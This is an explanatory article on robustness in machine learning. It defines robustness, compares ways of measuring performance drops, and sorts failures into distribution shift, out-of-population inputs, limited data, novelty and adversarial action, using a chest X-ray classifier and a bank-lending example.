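# Robustness in machine learning under five conditions: distribution shift, out-of-population inputs, limited data, novelty and adversarial action

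## What robustness means and what it is measured against

In machine learning, robustness is a learned system's ability to keep performing acceptably when its situation changes. For a program that reads chest X-rays, the change might be a new scanner or a person tampering with the images. Researchers use the word for both cases and many others, so calling a model robust tells readers little unless the writer also specifies what has to stay the same and what may change.

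### Training, testing and the assumption that joins them

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. A classifier is a learned function that assigns a label to an input. For example, it might take an X-ray and return "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A policy is a learned function that chooses actions, such as braking a car, and those actions affect the inputs it receives next.

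To train a classifier, developers collect inputs with known correct labels (the training set) and choose a loss, a number for how wrong a single prediction is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. A training algorithm then adjusts the classifier until its average loss on the training set is low. But the developers already know those labels. What they want is a low loss on inputs they have not seen. Write $P$ for the training distribution, the probability distribution from which the examples came. The quantity that matters is then the expected loss of the classifier $f$,

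$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)],$$

which averages the loss $\ell$ over every input $x$ and label $y$ that $P$ could produce, each counting in proportion to its probability. With the 0-or-1 loss this is the expected error rate, and accuracy is one minus that.

Nobody can compute $R(f)$ exactly, because nobody has access to all of $P$. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), a guide for the US Department of Defense, describes how developers usually estimate it. They set aside a test set that plays no part in training and compute the average loss on it. Error on the training set is a poor estimate because a classifier can do well there by memorising. Developers also commonly hold back 10–20% of the training data as a validation set, which they use to choose between candidate models.

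Inferring performance in use from a test score requires the further assumption that all examples in training, testing and deployment are independent draws from the same $P$. This is the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption, which Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, also call the closed-world assumption. If it holds, 92% on a large test set means about 92% in use, but otherwise the score may describe performance only on $P$.

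The assumption that training and deployment data are drawn independently from the same distribution often fails. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, mention two medical examples. A pneumonia classifier owed its good scores partly to hooks visible at the edges of the X-ray images. A system for diabetic eye disease matched certified ophthalmologists in development but could not grade many images from clinics in Thailand because of the lighting. With policies, observations are not independent even when the environment stays the same. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, give the example of a robot, where each observation depends on the ones before it.

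### A definition with four parts

Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as a relation. A target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ on a domain $D$ with tolerance $a$ if

$$d\big(T,\; T \mid do(M = m)\big) \le a \quad \text{for every } m \in D.$$

The target of robustness is whatever must stay stable. This is usually performance in use, but it can also be a single prediction or the system's explanation for one. Which measure of performance must stay stable depends on the application. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares a child-safety video filter with a shoplifting detector. The filter can reject some harmless videos as long as the ones it shows are safe, while the shop may accept false alarms if the detector catches most thieves.

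The modifier is what changes. It is most often the distribution of inputs in deployment, but it can also be the size of the training set or a setting of the training algorithm. The notation $do(M = m)$ comes from the theory of causation and means that someone sets the modifier to $m$, as in an experiment, rather than observing that value. This distinction matters because if the hospital with the new scanner also treats sicker patients, comparing hospitals mixes the effect of the scanner with that of the patients. The intervention can be hypothetical, because the definition concerns what would happen if someone carried it out.

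The domain is the range of changes under consideration. It has to be limited because every model does badly on some distributions. The tolerance is how much change, measured by the distance $d$, is acceptable, and it depends on the application. Freiesleben and Grote would allow much less for a tool that supports clinical decisions than for one that spots emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

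Suppose a classifier labels 92% of images correctly on the scanners it was trained for, and 85% on a new one. The target is accuracy, the modifier is the scanner, and the distance is 7 percentage points. The classifier is therefore robust to the new scanner at a tolerance of 10 points, but not at a tolerance of 5. If the domain also includes a second new scanner, on which accuracy falls 13 points to 79%, the classifier is no longer robust even at a tolerance of 10, because the condition has to hold for every $m$. A condition on the average fall would still be met, since the average over the two scanners is exactly 10 points.

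Read literally, the formula also counts improvements as failures, because a rise from 80% to 92% is a change of 12 points. Ben Braiek and Khomh adapt the definition so that only degradation counts, which is surely what most people mean when the target is performance.

The definition leaves the user to choose the tolerance, and the law has so far left it largely open too. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness, but Tamponi and colleagues point out that it sets no metrics or thresholds and leaves the detail to technical standards.

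A robustness requirement can also be too strict. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, considers requiring a classifier of handwritten digits that labels an image "2" to give the same label to every realistic image within some fixed distance $\epsilon$. Suppose an image labelled "2" can be gradually turned into one that is not, in steps smaller than $\epsilon$, through realistic images only. The requirement then forces every image along the path to be labelled "2", including the last, which is a contradiction. If such a path exists between any two realistic images, a classifier can meet the requirement only by labelling all of them "2" or none of them. Letting $\epsilon$ shrink near the boundary between labels avoids this, but then practically any ordinary neural network passes, however badly trained. Hornischer sees more promise in a probabilistic version, in which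 the label has to hold for most nearby images (for example, more than 70%, with closer images weighted more heavily).

### Score, drop and worst case

People often confuse three numbers in the scanner example: the score after the change (85% on the first new scanner), the drop from the earlier score (7 points), and the worst score over the set of changes (79%). A hospital that owns the first new scanner needs the score to estimate how many patients the classifier will get wrong. An engineer needs the drop to measure how much the new scanner hurts performance. A buyer who doesn't know in advance which scanner the images will come from needs the worst score.

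The drop is the easiest measure to misread. A classifier that ignores the image and tosses a coin averages 50% accuracy on every scanner. Its expected drop is zero, so its accuracy counts as robust at any tolerance, even though it cannot detect pneumonia. Freiesleben and Grote address this by requiring good performance under training conditions before robustness can be usefully discussed.

Less contrived cases occur in real data. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested programs that predict where road users will go next, using about 45,000 recorded driving scenes. In one test, they held out the 15% of scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users, deleted those road users, and measured how far the best of six predicted end points lay from the real one. They included a deliberately naive predictor whose input includes neither the map nor any other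 road user.

| Predictor | Error on familiar scenes | Error on held-out scenes | Rise in metres | Rise in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 11.36 m | 12.76 m | 1.39 | 12.3% |
| SceneTransformer | 4.43 m | 5.45 m | 1.03 | 23.2% |
| MTR | 3.24 m | 3.93 m | 0.69 | 21.3% |
| AutoBot | 2.63 m | 3.34 m | 0.72 | 27.4% |
| Wayformer | 2.43 m | 2.94 m | 0.52 | 21.3% |

The naive predictor is the most robust of the five by percentage but the least robust in metres, and its error on the held-out scenes is more than four times Wayformer's. The two ways of measuring the drop can therefore rank the same models in opposite orders. Deleting other road users should make no difference to the naive predictor, which never sees them, so its 12% rise in error presumably comes from the held-out scenes being harder. Some of the rise for the other models probably does too. Navarro and colleagues trained each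 model only once per test, so the small gaps between the better models may not mean much.

They propose reporting both quality, which compares a model with the naive predictor, and stability, which compares it with the same model trained and tested on a random split of the scenes. In this test, Wayformer scores 3.10 for quality and 0.92 for stability, while the naive predictor scores 1.00 and 0.95. Ranking by stability alone would therefore put the naive predictor ahead of Wayformer, the better model.

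*CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers under gradually increasing changes, such as a cartoon style. It found that the ranking of models by accuracy drop depends on how large the change is. Larger models also scored as more robust, but partly because they started with higher accuracy.

A worst-case score covers only the conditions included in the test. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) averages degradation over severity within each of eight fault scenarios, then takes the maximum, so the score can hide the effect of a single very severe fault. The benchmark separately reports absolute error without faults and in the worst scenario. That scenario can differ between models, so their worst-case errors may not compare them under the same fault.

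The same distinction applies to single questions. When a language model takes a multiple-choice test several times with the options in different orders, an average accuracy of 0.5 can mean that it always gets the same half of the questions right, or that it has an even chance on every question. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) therefore proposes "worst accuracy", which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order tried. A model that always gets the same half right still scores 0.5 on this metric, while a model with an even chance on every question scores practically zero if its answers are independent across 24 orders.

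### Is it a separate concept?

Generalization, in the narrow sense, means doing well on unseen data from the training distribution. Sources disagree about whether robustness is anything more than that. NIST, the US standards agency, treats "robustness or generalizability" as one property. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, count robustness as one of six types of generalization. Brown and colleagues list the two separately, and *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) also distinguishes them, calling for small errors both inside and outside the training distribution.

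This is partly a question of terminology. If generalization means performance on any new data, it includes robust performance. Freiesleben and Grote object that this wider notion has no success conditions, because nobody has said which distributions count or how large a drop in performance is too large. That objection seems weak, since anyone could add a domain and a tolerance to "generalization" and get their definition under another name. Their point that predictions and explanations can also be robust is stronger. The practical question is whether a good score on ordinary test data makes a test under changed conditions unnecessary.

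A theorem of Xu and Mannor might suggest that it does. They call a learning algorithm robust if one can divide the space of examples into $K$ cells, fixed in advance, so that a training example and a new example in the same cell always have losses within $\epsilon$ of each other. With $n$ independent training examples and losses between 0 and $B$, the gap between training loss and expected loss is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

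$$\epsilon + B\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For 100 cells, 10,000 examples, $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is about 0.12. They also prove that a weaker form of this robustness is both necessary and sufficient for generalization as the amount of data grows. But the modifier here is tiny, since it swaps a training example for a near neighbour. The proof also requires new examples to land in each cell about as often as the training examples did, which fails when the distribution changes.

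The best empirical case for reduction is *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, by Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026). They gave nine language models 100 questions from each of six datasets, with each question in 24 versions that differed in wording, worked examples, random noise and similar features. They then counted how often a model gave the same answer to all 24 versions. Task performance explained 92.4% of the variance in this consistency. They conclude that a model becomes robust largely as a result of mastering a task, and that researchers could spend less effort on measuring robustness.

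For light rewording this may well be right, though not without exception. On the reading-comprehension set BoolQ, two models one point apart in performance gave consistent answers to 78% and 56% of the questions. Consistency was also well above a chance baseline, but that baseline assumes that errors are independent across the 24 versions, so beating it may show little more than that some questions are hard in every wording. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say that the result may not extend to strong attacks or to changes that alter the meaning.

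A model that is more robust to attacks can be less accurate on ordinary inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that in a simple setting a classifier has to give up ordinary accuracy to withstand small hostile changes to its inputs, and saw a similar trade-off in more complex settings. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not inherent and attributes it to current training methods. Either way, accuracy and robustness are different quantities and need separate tests.

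Robustness might also be reduced to uncertainty, an estimate of how likely a system is to be wrong. Freiesleben and Grote's argument against this reduction is more convincing. Uncertainty estimates weight each scenario by its probability, whereas robustness treats every scenario in the domain equally. Suppose one image in a hundred comes from a scanner on which accuracy is 60%, and the rest come from scanners on which it is 92%. Expected accuracy is 91.7%, barely below 92%, but the classifier is not robust at a tolerance of 10 points, or even 30.

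Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish a prediction's uncertainty, which is how much doubt there is, from its robustness, which is how much doubt there could be before the prediction changed. To measure robustness, they mix the classifier's learned probabilities with a share $\epsilon$ of any other distribution and raise $\epsilon$ until the label can flip. This happens at $\epsilon = \Delta/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two most probable labels, each taken jointly with the input's features. For example, a classifier might favour the same diagnosis by 75% to 25% for two patients. If the first patient's combination of features occurs in 4% of cases, $\Delta$ is 0.02 and the label can flip at a contamination of about 2%. If the second patient's combination occurs in 0.04% of cases, a contamination of about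 0.02% is enough, even though the classifier is equally confident. On 14 small public datasets, measures that combined robustness with uncertainty could identify unreliable predictions better than either did alone. The datasets had at most 3,000 records each, so it is unclear how far this result applies to large neural networks.

### Five conditions

A modifier can be almost anything, but much of the research concerns five conditions. Distribution shift means that inputs, labels or pairings of them occur at different rates in deployment than in training, as when a bad winter triples the share of pneumonia cases. An out-of-population input comes from a group, site or category that the training sample did not draw on, such as a child's X-ray when every training image showed an adult. Limited data means there are too few examples to learn the task, or to measure performance on it, reliably,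 even if nothing has shifted. Novelty is a lasting change in the world that the system's model cannot represent and that the system must adapt to, such as the emergence of a disease for which the classifier has no label. Adversarial action means that someone who wants the system to fail chooses its inputs or training data. The literature often groups several of these conditions together as "out-of-distribution" (OOD), a label that can cover any input unlike the training data and is of little use until someone specifies the kind of difference.

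## How to tell which condition a failure belongs to

A mislabelled X-ray looks much the same whatever went wrong, but the remedies differ. Collecting more images of rare cases helps if the classifier saw too few of them in training, and does nothing about a disease for which it has no label. Five questions separate the conditions in most cases, and it helps to ask them in this order:

1. Did someone choose the input, or tamper with the training data, to make the system fail? If so, the failure is a case of adversarial action.
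2. Does the input lie in the support of the training data, the set of inputs to which the training distribution gives positive probability? If not, it is an out-of-population input or a case of novelty.
3. Does the question put to the system still have a right answer among its labels or actions? If not, the system can only decline to answer until someone gives it a new label or action.
4. Has the world changed lastingly? A lasting change that the system's model cannot represent is novelty. A stray input with no right label is just an out-of-population input.
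5. Were there enough training examples of this kind? If not, the problem is limited data. If there were, but such inputs or their pairings with labels have since become more or less common, the problem is distribution shift.

A failure can also belong to none of the five conditions. A classifier that is 92% accurate gets 8% of images wrong even when nothing has changed, and most of those errors may come only from the classifier's ordinary limits.

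Intention comes first because an opponent can exploit any of the other weaknesses, and will look for a new one after the developers repair the old one. The question about support comes before the one about numbers because having no examples is a different problem from having few. A standard remedy for distribution shift shows why. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, describe importance reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each training example by

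$$w(x,y) = \frac{P_{\text{deployment}}(x,y)}{P_{\text{training}}(x,y)}.$$

If pneumonia rises from 5% to 15% of patients and looks the same as before, reweighting the training data gives each pneumonia image a weight of 3 and every other image a weight of about 0.89. If a group is absent from the training data, calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero, and there are no images to reweight. If a group has a dozen images, its weight can be calculated, but the result for that group depends entirely on those dozen.

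The question about lasting change doesn't settle anything by itself. If a hospital's patients grow older every year, the change is permanent, but a classifier that has seen plenty of old patients faces only a shift. (Policies complicate several of the answers, because their own actions affect which inputs they see next.)

### One classifier, six failures

Suppose a hospital group trains a classifier on 40,000 chest X-rays of adults from four hospitals, with the labels "clear", "pneumonia" and "collapsed lung".

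In a bad winter, the share of patients with pneumonia triples from 5% to 15%. The classifier still detects 90% of pneumonia cases, so the number it misses rises from 5 to 15 in every 1,000 patients. None of the images is unusual. Nobody could identify this failure as distribution shift from a single X-ray, because a shift is a property of many inputs taken together.

A doctor then uses the classifier on an infant. Infants have a large thymus, a gland behind the breastbone. The classifier mistakes its shadow for pneumonia, although the correct label, "clear", was one of its possible outputs.

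Another patient has a severely curved spine and a collapsed lung, and the classifier misses the collapsed lung. Such patients are exactly as common as they were in training, but only 12 of the 40,000 training images show one.

Later, a new lung disease that needs its own treatment spreads and becomes a permanent part of the hospitals' work. The classifier labels it "pneumonia", but any of its three labels would have been wrong.

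A man making an insurance claim alters a few pixels in an X-ray of his healthy chest so that the classifier returns "pneumonia". A second claimant, who has heard that the classifier has trouble with infants' X-rays, submits one as her own.

| Failure | Chosen to cause failure? | In the support? | Right label available? | Lasting change? | Enough examples? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
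| Bad winter | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Distribution shift |
| Infant patient | No | No | Yes | No | None | Out-of-population input |
| Curved spine | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Limited data |
| New disease | No | No | No | Yes | None | Novelty |
| Altered pixels | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Adversarial action |
| Infant's X-ray in a claim | Yes | No | Yes | No | None | Adversarial action and out-of-population input |

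The second claimant's case is a reason to ask all five questions even when the answer to the first is yes. The hospitals need to add infants to the training set and also check that the X-ray belongs to the claimant. Either remedy would stop her, but if the hospitals only added infants, the next claimant could look for another group they left out, and if they only checked whose X-ray it was, real infants would still get wrong diagnoses.

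The doctor and the second claimant could have submitted the same file. No program can therefore determine intention from the image alone, and someone has to know where the image came from.

### Why the question about support is hard

In practice, the question about support is whether the procedure that collected the training images could have produced the image in question. It could not have produced the infant's image, because the hospitals contributed only adults. A literal reading of the question is not useful because scanners add random noise, which gives practically any pattern of pixels, including the altered X-ray in the table, some tiny positive probability.

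Flagging inputs with a low estimated probability density is an unreliable way to detect those from outside the training distribution, as *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) explains. Take a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in 1,000 dimensions, with variance 1 in each. Its density is highest at the centre, yet nearly all samples lie between 29 and 34 units away, so a region can have high density and in practice contain no samples. This helps explain a result by Nalisnick and colleagues that surprised many people: a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles did not assign the expected low densities to photographs of house numbers. *Falsehoods* recommends instead comparing the hypothesis that the input came from the training distribution with the hypothesis that it came from a particular alternative, which someone has to specify.

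Another popular approach is to flag inputs that the classifier is uncertain about, or whose internal features are far from those of the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither quantity measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs need not learn what distinguishes them from everything else, so it may confidently label a picture of something else as a cat or a dog. The X-ray classifier could be just as confident about the infant's X-ray.

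There is also no sharp line between inputs inside the sampled population and inputs outside it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) compares the problem to the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else. The paper studies the cases in between using 64 generated sets of 5,000 images that differ by degrees in content and appearance. If the hospitals' youngest training patient was 18, a 17-year-old is formally outside the sampled population, but the classifier will probably do fine. So when a failure involves an out-of-population input, that is a possible cause that still needs to be checked.

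Outsiders often can't tell which condition a large language model's failure belongs to. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for experiments in which researchers claim to test generalization without establishing how the test data relate to the training data. Sometimes the researchers had the training data but didn't check it. In other cases the developer never released the training text, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a supposedly new question was new. Hupkes and colleagues found that the share of such experiments was growing, and consider this a step in the wrong direction.

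### Rival classifications

Researchers have divided up these failures in other ways, usually because they wanted to sort something else, such as datasets, experiments or legal duties.

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the usual definition of OOD data as data from a different distribution. Two hospitals never have exactly the same mix of patients, so on that definition almost all deployment data is OOD, and a method that handles one kind of difference can be mistaken for a solution to all of them. They distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Judging by the names, these are roughly altered versions of the training data (a darkened X-ray), data from a similar source (a fifth hospital), data from outside what the training set covered (a photograph of a cat) and manufactured data. These terms are clearly better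 than "OOD" for describing a benchmark. But the classification ignores motives, so it puts the doctor's infant and the second claimant's infant in the same category. It also has no place for the patient with the curved spine, because that case involves no difference in distribution.

Yang (2021) separates semantic shift, in which inputs belong to classes missing from the training data, from covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the classes are the same. This distinction is close to the question of whether a right answer still exists, but it doesn't cover whether the change will last. A knee X-ray uploaded by mistake and an X-ray showing the new disease are both semantic shifts, but the hospital should reject the knee X-ray and create a label for the disease.

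The BROAD benchmark, from *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023), covers five types of shift, including new classes and adversarial changes to images. Grouping these makes sense if the aim is to detect unusual inputs and pass them to a human, but less sense if the aim is to answer correctly. A classifier hardened against adversarial changes could still correctly label an altered X-ray "clear", but however accurate it becomes, it can't correctly label an image from a class it has no label for.

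The simplest division is between adversarial and non-adversarial robustness. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, define the first as robustness to deliberate changes meant to mislead a model, and the second as robustness to changes without malicious intent, such as sensor noise, weather or drift over time. They note that distribution shift can occur in both, which follows from the definitions because "adversarial" describes someone's purpose and "shift" describes a difference in the data. This division captures the most important distinction, but it doesn't separate the bad winter, the infant, the curved spine and the new disease, which are all "non-adversarial".

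European law makes a similar division. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, and it covers attacks by outsiders in a separate paragraph on cybersecurity. For errors and faults, it suggests technical redundancy, such as backups and fail-safe plans. Backups help when a sensor breaks, but a second copy of the X-ray classifier would misread the infant in the same way as the first. Article 10 covers whether training data are representative, so a company that read only Article 15 could overlook two or three of the five conditions.

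These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the Act. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists the new dates. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the obligations begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, which presumably includes an X-ray classifier sold as a medical device, the obligations begin on 2 August 2028.

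Hupkes and colleagues classify experiments on language models along five axes: the motivation for the test, the type of generalization, the type of shift, its source, and its locus (the stages of training and testing between which it occurs). Adversarially constructed data falls under the source axis, as one way to generate a test set. That is reasonable for a catalogue of experiments, but it treats an opponent as a data-collection method, and no axis records whether a change is permanent or how many examples the model had. The locus axis does distinguish between stages of training, which the five questions do not. Developers first train a language model on general text and then often train it further on a specific task. An input can be familiar from the first stage and absent from the second, so we need to specify which stage's training data we mean before we can say whether the input lies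 in its support.

Liu and colleagues sort shifts by cause, into selection bias, spurious correlation and label shift. Their selection bias category covers both out-of-population inputs and shifts that reweighting might help with. Their example is a classifier trained on photographs of chairs and bikes and then tested on paintings of them. If the training set contained no paintings, the paintings are out-of-population inputs and reweighting can't help. If it contained some, reweighting might help.

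Liu and colleagues also define "label shift" differently from Hupkes and colleagues. They use it for a change in how often each label occurs, as in the bad winter, while Hupkes and colleagues use it for a change in which label is right for the same input, which others call concept shift. Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. Reweighting can correct for a change in label frequency, but it can't help a classifier that sees only the phrase, because no single answer is right for both products. Hupkes and colleagues describe adding the product category to the input as a fix. A claim that a model is "robust to label shift" is therefore hard to interpret without checking which definition the paper uses.

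### When people adapt to the model

The question about intention is hardest to answer when people change their behaviour because of the model, and do so for their own benefit. Deploying a model can change the data it then receives, a situation known as performative prediction. Write $\theta$ for the model's settings and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. The expected loss becomes

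$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)].$$

In the ordinary expected loss, the distribution $P$ stays fixed while developers look for a better classifier. Here $\theta$ determines both the classifier and the distribution, so every adjustment to the classifier also changes the data. This can happen even when nobody is trying to manipulate the system. If doctors start ordering X-rays for milder coughs because the classifier is quick, the average image will show less disease.

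Strategic classification is the special case in which people spend money or effort to change their own inputs and get a better label. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 60. Scores are initially spread evenly from 0 to 100, and exactly the applicants who start at 60 or above would repay. Once applicants know the rule, they will raise their scores by up to 10 points if it gets them a loan, using tricks that don't affect whether they repay. Everyone who started between 50 and 60 now scores 60, so the bank makes bad loans to 10% of all applicants.

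Suppose the bank now learns from its data by raising the threshold one point each year if at least half of the people who score exactly at the threshold fail to repay. When the threshold is 61, those people have true scores between 51 and 61, and 90% of them default. At 65, half default. At 66, only 40% default, so the bank stops, and it still makes bad loans to the 4% of applicants whose true scores are between 56 and 60.

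A threshold of 66 is "performatively stable", meaning that the bank cannot improve on it using the data that threshold produces. But a threshold of 70 would be better, because only applicants with true scores of 60 or more can reach it, and the bank makes no mistakes. The bank could discover this by anticipating how applicants will react, but not by retraining on what they did last year. At 70, good applicants with true scores between 60 and 70 have to resort to tricks to get loans they deserved anyway.

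All of this looks like distribution shift in the bank's records, since the scores move after every change to the rule. It also looks like an attack to the bank. An applicant with a true score of 57 wants the bank to make a mistake, and so fits the definition of an adversary. One with a true score of 62 who uses the same trick doesn't fit it, because that applicant wants the bank to decide correctly. An applicant who raises the score by paying off debts may become more likely to repay, in which case the higher score doesn't mislead the bank.

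A workable approach is to check whether the right answer changes along with the input. When paying off debts changes both, the bank's own model has caused a shift, and the bank can retrain on the new data, perhaps repeatedly. When only the input changes, the bank can't tell the 57s from the 62s, so it should plan as it would for an opponent and write down a threat model, a statement of what applicants know, what they may change and what they want. In both cases, a test on data from before the bank's rule became known is weak evidence of how well the rule will work.

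Article 15 of the AI Act partly covers this. It requires developers to deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, but only in systems that continue to learn after release. The requirement does not clearly apply to the bank's first threshold, which stays at 60, even though applicants adapt to it.

### Where the research has gone

Researchers have studied some of the five conditions more than others, often in separate areas of research. *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a survey the Future of Life Institute prepared for a conference, has main headings for foundations, verification, validation, security and control. It lists robustness to distributional shift four levels below validation, as part of managing uncertainty, and adversarial machine learning under security. "Concept drift", a common name for gradual change in what a model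 is supposed to predict, is in a different branch of validation, on learning realistic models of the world.

The best-known count comes from Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They started from a map that groups scientific papers by who cites whom, searched it for keywords, and then checked the resulting clusters by hand. Three clusters had a substantial amount of robustness research:

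| Cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant to robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause failure) | 4,406 | 96% |
| Adversarial examples, tampering with training data, hidden backdoors, some cybersecurity | 967 | 82% |
| Testing and verification, with some adversarial examples | 781 | 79% |

The largest cluster has 72% of the papers, and the other two also include work on adversarial examples. Toner and Acharya suggest that the topic's prestige may have led researchers to neglect related problems.

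That may be true, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. The robustness keywords included "adversarial example", "adversarial learning" and "machine learning security", but not "distributional shift", which Toner and Acharya left out because researchers use it across so many areas of machine learning. The count could therefore have missed a great many papers on shift, especially if they are scattered among clusters on topics such as medical imaging and translation. Toner and Acharya also acknowledge that their clusters are not a comprehensive sample. The count does show that researchers on adversarial examples form a large community whose members cite one another.

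Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 experiments from 449 papers on language processing that had a form of "generalisation" or "generalise" in the title or abstract. The vast majority concerned covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right label for each input does not. More than 30% tested whether a model carries over from one domain of text to another, such as from news to social media, and only 3% were motivated by fairness. Since a search for security terms finds mostly attacks and a search for "generalisation" finds mostly shifts, we can't tell from either which condition has received more work overall.

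The newest count, by Owotogbe and colleagues, covers software instead of papers. They found 28 open-source tools for assessing robustness on GitHub as of January 2026. Only 5 had received any change to their main code in the previous 180 days. Most of the tools dealt only with adversarial robustness, and 89.1% of the attacks they support were evasion attacks, which alter an input at the time of use. This search was also biased, towards adversarial tools, because its 43 search terms came from the documentation of 11 known tools and many contained the word "adversarial". Even so, a hospital looking for ready-made robustness software would probably find much more for testing its classifier against altered pixels than for testing it on infants.

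## Distribution shift

During one bad winter, hospitals received familiar kinds of X-rays in different proportions than usual. Other shifts change which inputs are common, or which label is correct for the same input. A remedy for one kind of shift can be useless against another, so choosing a remedy requires knowing which part of the distribution has changed.

### Four kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ splits into factors in two ways:

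$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

Here $P(x)$ is how often each input occurs, and $P(y\mid x)$ is how likely each label is, given the input. Similarly, $P(y)$ is how often each label occurs, and $P(x\mid y)$ is how likely each input is, given the label. If the data fall into groups $g$, such as hospitals or age bands, the joint distribution is a mixture of the groups' distributions, weighted by $P(g)$.

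| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y\mid x)$ | More patients are elderly, but a given image is as likely as before to show pneumonia |
| Label shift | $P(y)$ | $P(x\mid y)$ | Pneumonia becomes more common but looks the same |
| Concept shift | $P(y\mid x)$ | Sometimes $P(x)$ | Doctors adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia, so some images get a different label |
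| Subpopulation shift | $P(g)$ | $P(x,y\mid g)$ | One of the four hospitals doubles its share of the patients |

The definitions of covariate and concept shift follow *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025). The paper also counts the arrival of new classes as concept shift, as when a classifier of cats and dogs is shown a fox. That is a different problem, because none of the classifier's labels is correct for the fox. The definition of subpopulation shift comes from *Wilds* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts.

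These kinds of shift overlap. Label shift usually changes $P(y\mid x)$ as well, and would then count as concept shift under Tamang and colleagues' definition. For example, when pneumonia becomes more common, an ambiguous shadow on an X-ray is more likely to be pneumonia. Which factor stays fixed often depends on how the data were generated. A disease causes the shadows on an X-ray, so $P(x\mid y)$ is more likely to stay fixed in that case. When a moderator reads a comment and decides whether it is abusive, the label depends on the input, so $P(y\mid x)$ is more likely to stay fixed.

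Real datasets can mix different kinds of shift. *NICO++* (2023) estimated covariate and concept shift in nine image benchmarks, two of them from *Wilds*. Its own benchmark had the most covariate shift and the least concept shift, which the paper presents as an advantage. This seems right for a test of generalization, because if the correct label for the same picture changes, a classifier that sees only the picture can't be right both times.

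### Label shift in numbers

Suppose a classifier detects 90% of pneumonia cases (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of patients without pneumonia (its specificity). Developers test it on 1,000 patients, half of whom have pneumonia. A clinic then uses it on 1,000 patients, 5% of whom have pneumonia.

| | Test, 50% ill | Clinic, 5% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive result | 450 | 45 |
| Ill, negative result | 50 | 5 |
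| Healthy, positive result | 50 | 95 |
| Healthy, negative result | 450 | 855 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 90% | 32% |

Accuracy stays at 90% despite the change in the proportion of ill patients, because the classifier is equally accurate on ill and healthy patients. A clinic that monitored only accuracy would therefore not notice that about two in three positive results are now false alarms, or that negative results have become more reliable, with 99.4% of them correct.

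If the shift is pure label shift, the clinic can correct for it without any newly labelled images. It multiplies the classifier's odds of pneumonia by the ratio of the new odds of disease to the old. Those odds fell from 1:1 to 1:19, so a reported probability of 90%, which is odds of 9:1, becomes 9:19, or 32%. The clinic can also work out the new prevalence $\pi$ from the share of positive results, which equals $0.9\pi + 0.1(1-\pi)$. Here that share is 14%, so $\pi = 5\%$.

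Now suppose the share of positive results rises to 22%. Under label shift, this means prevalence has risen to 15%. But if a new scanner had raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 18%, the clinic would see the same 22% with prevalence still at 5%. The clinic can't distinguish the two cases by the share of positive results alone, and preparing more hospital beds is the right response only if prevalence has risen.

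### Why a guarantee needs an assumption

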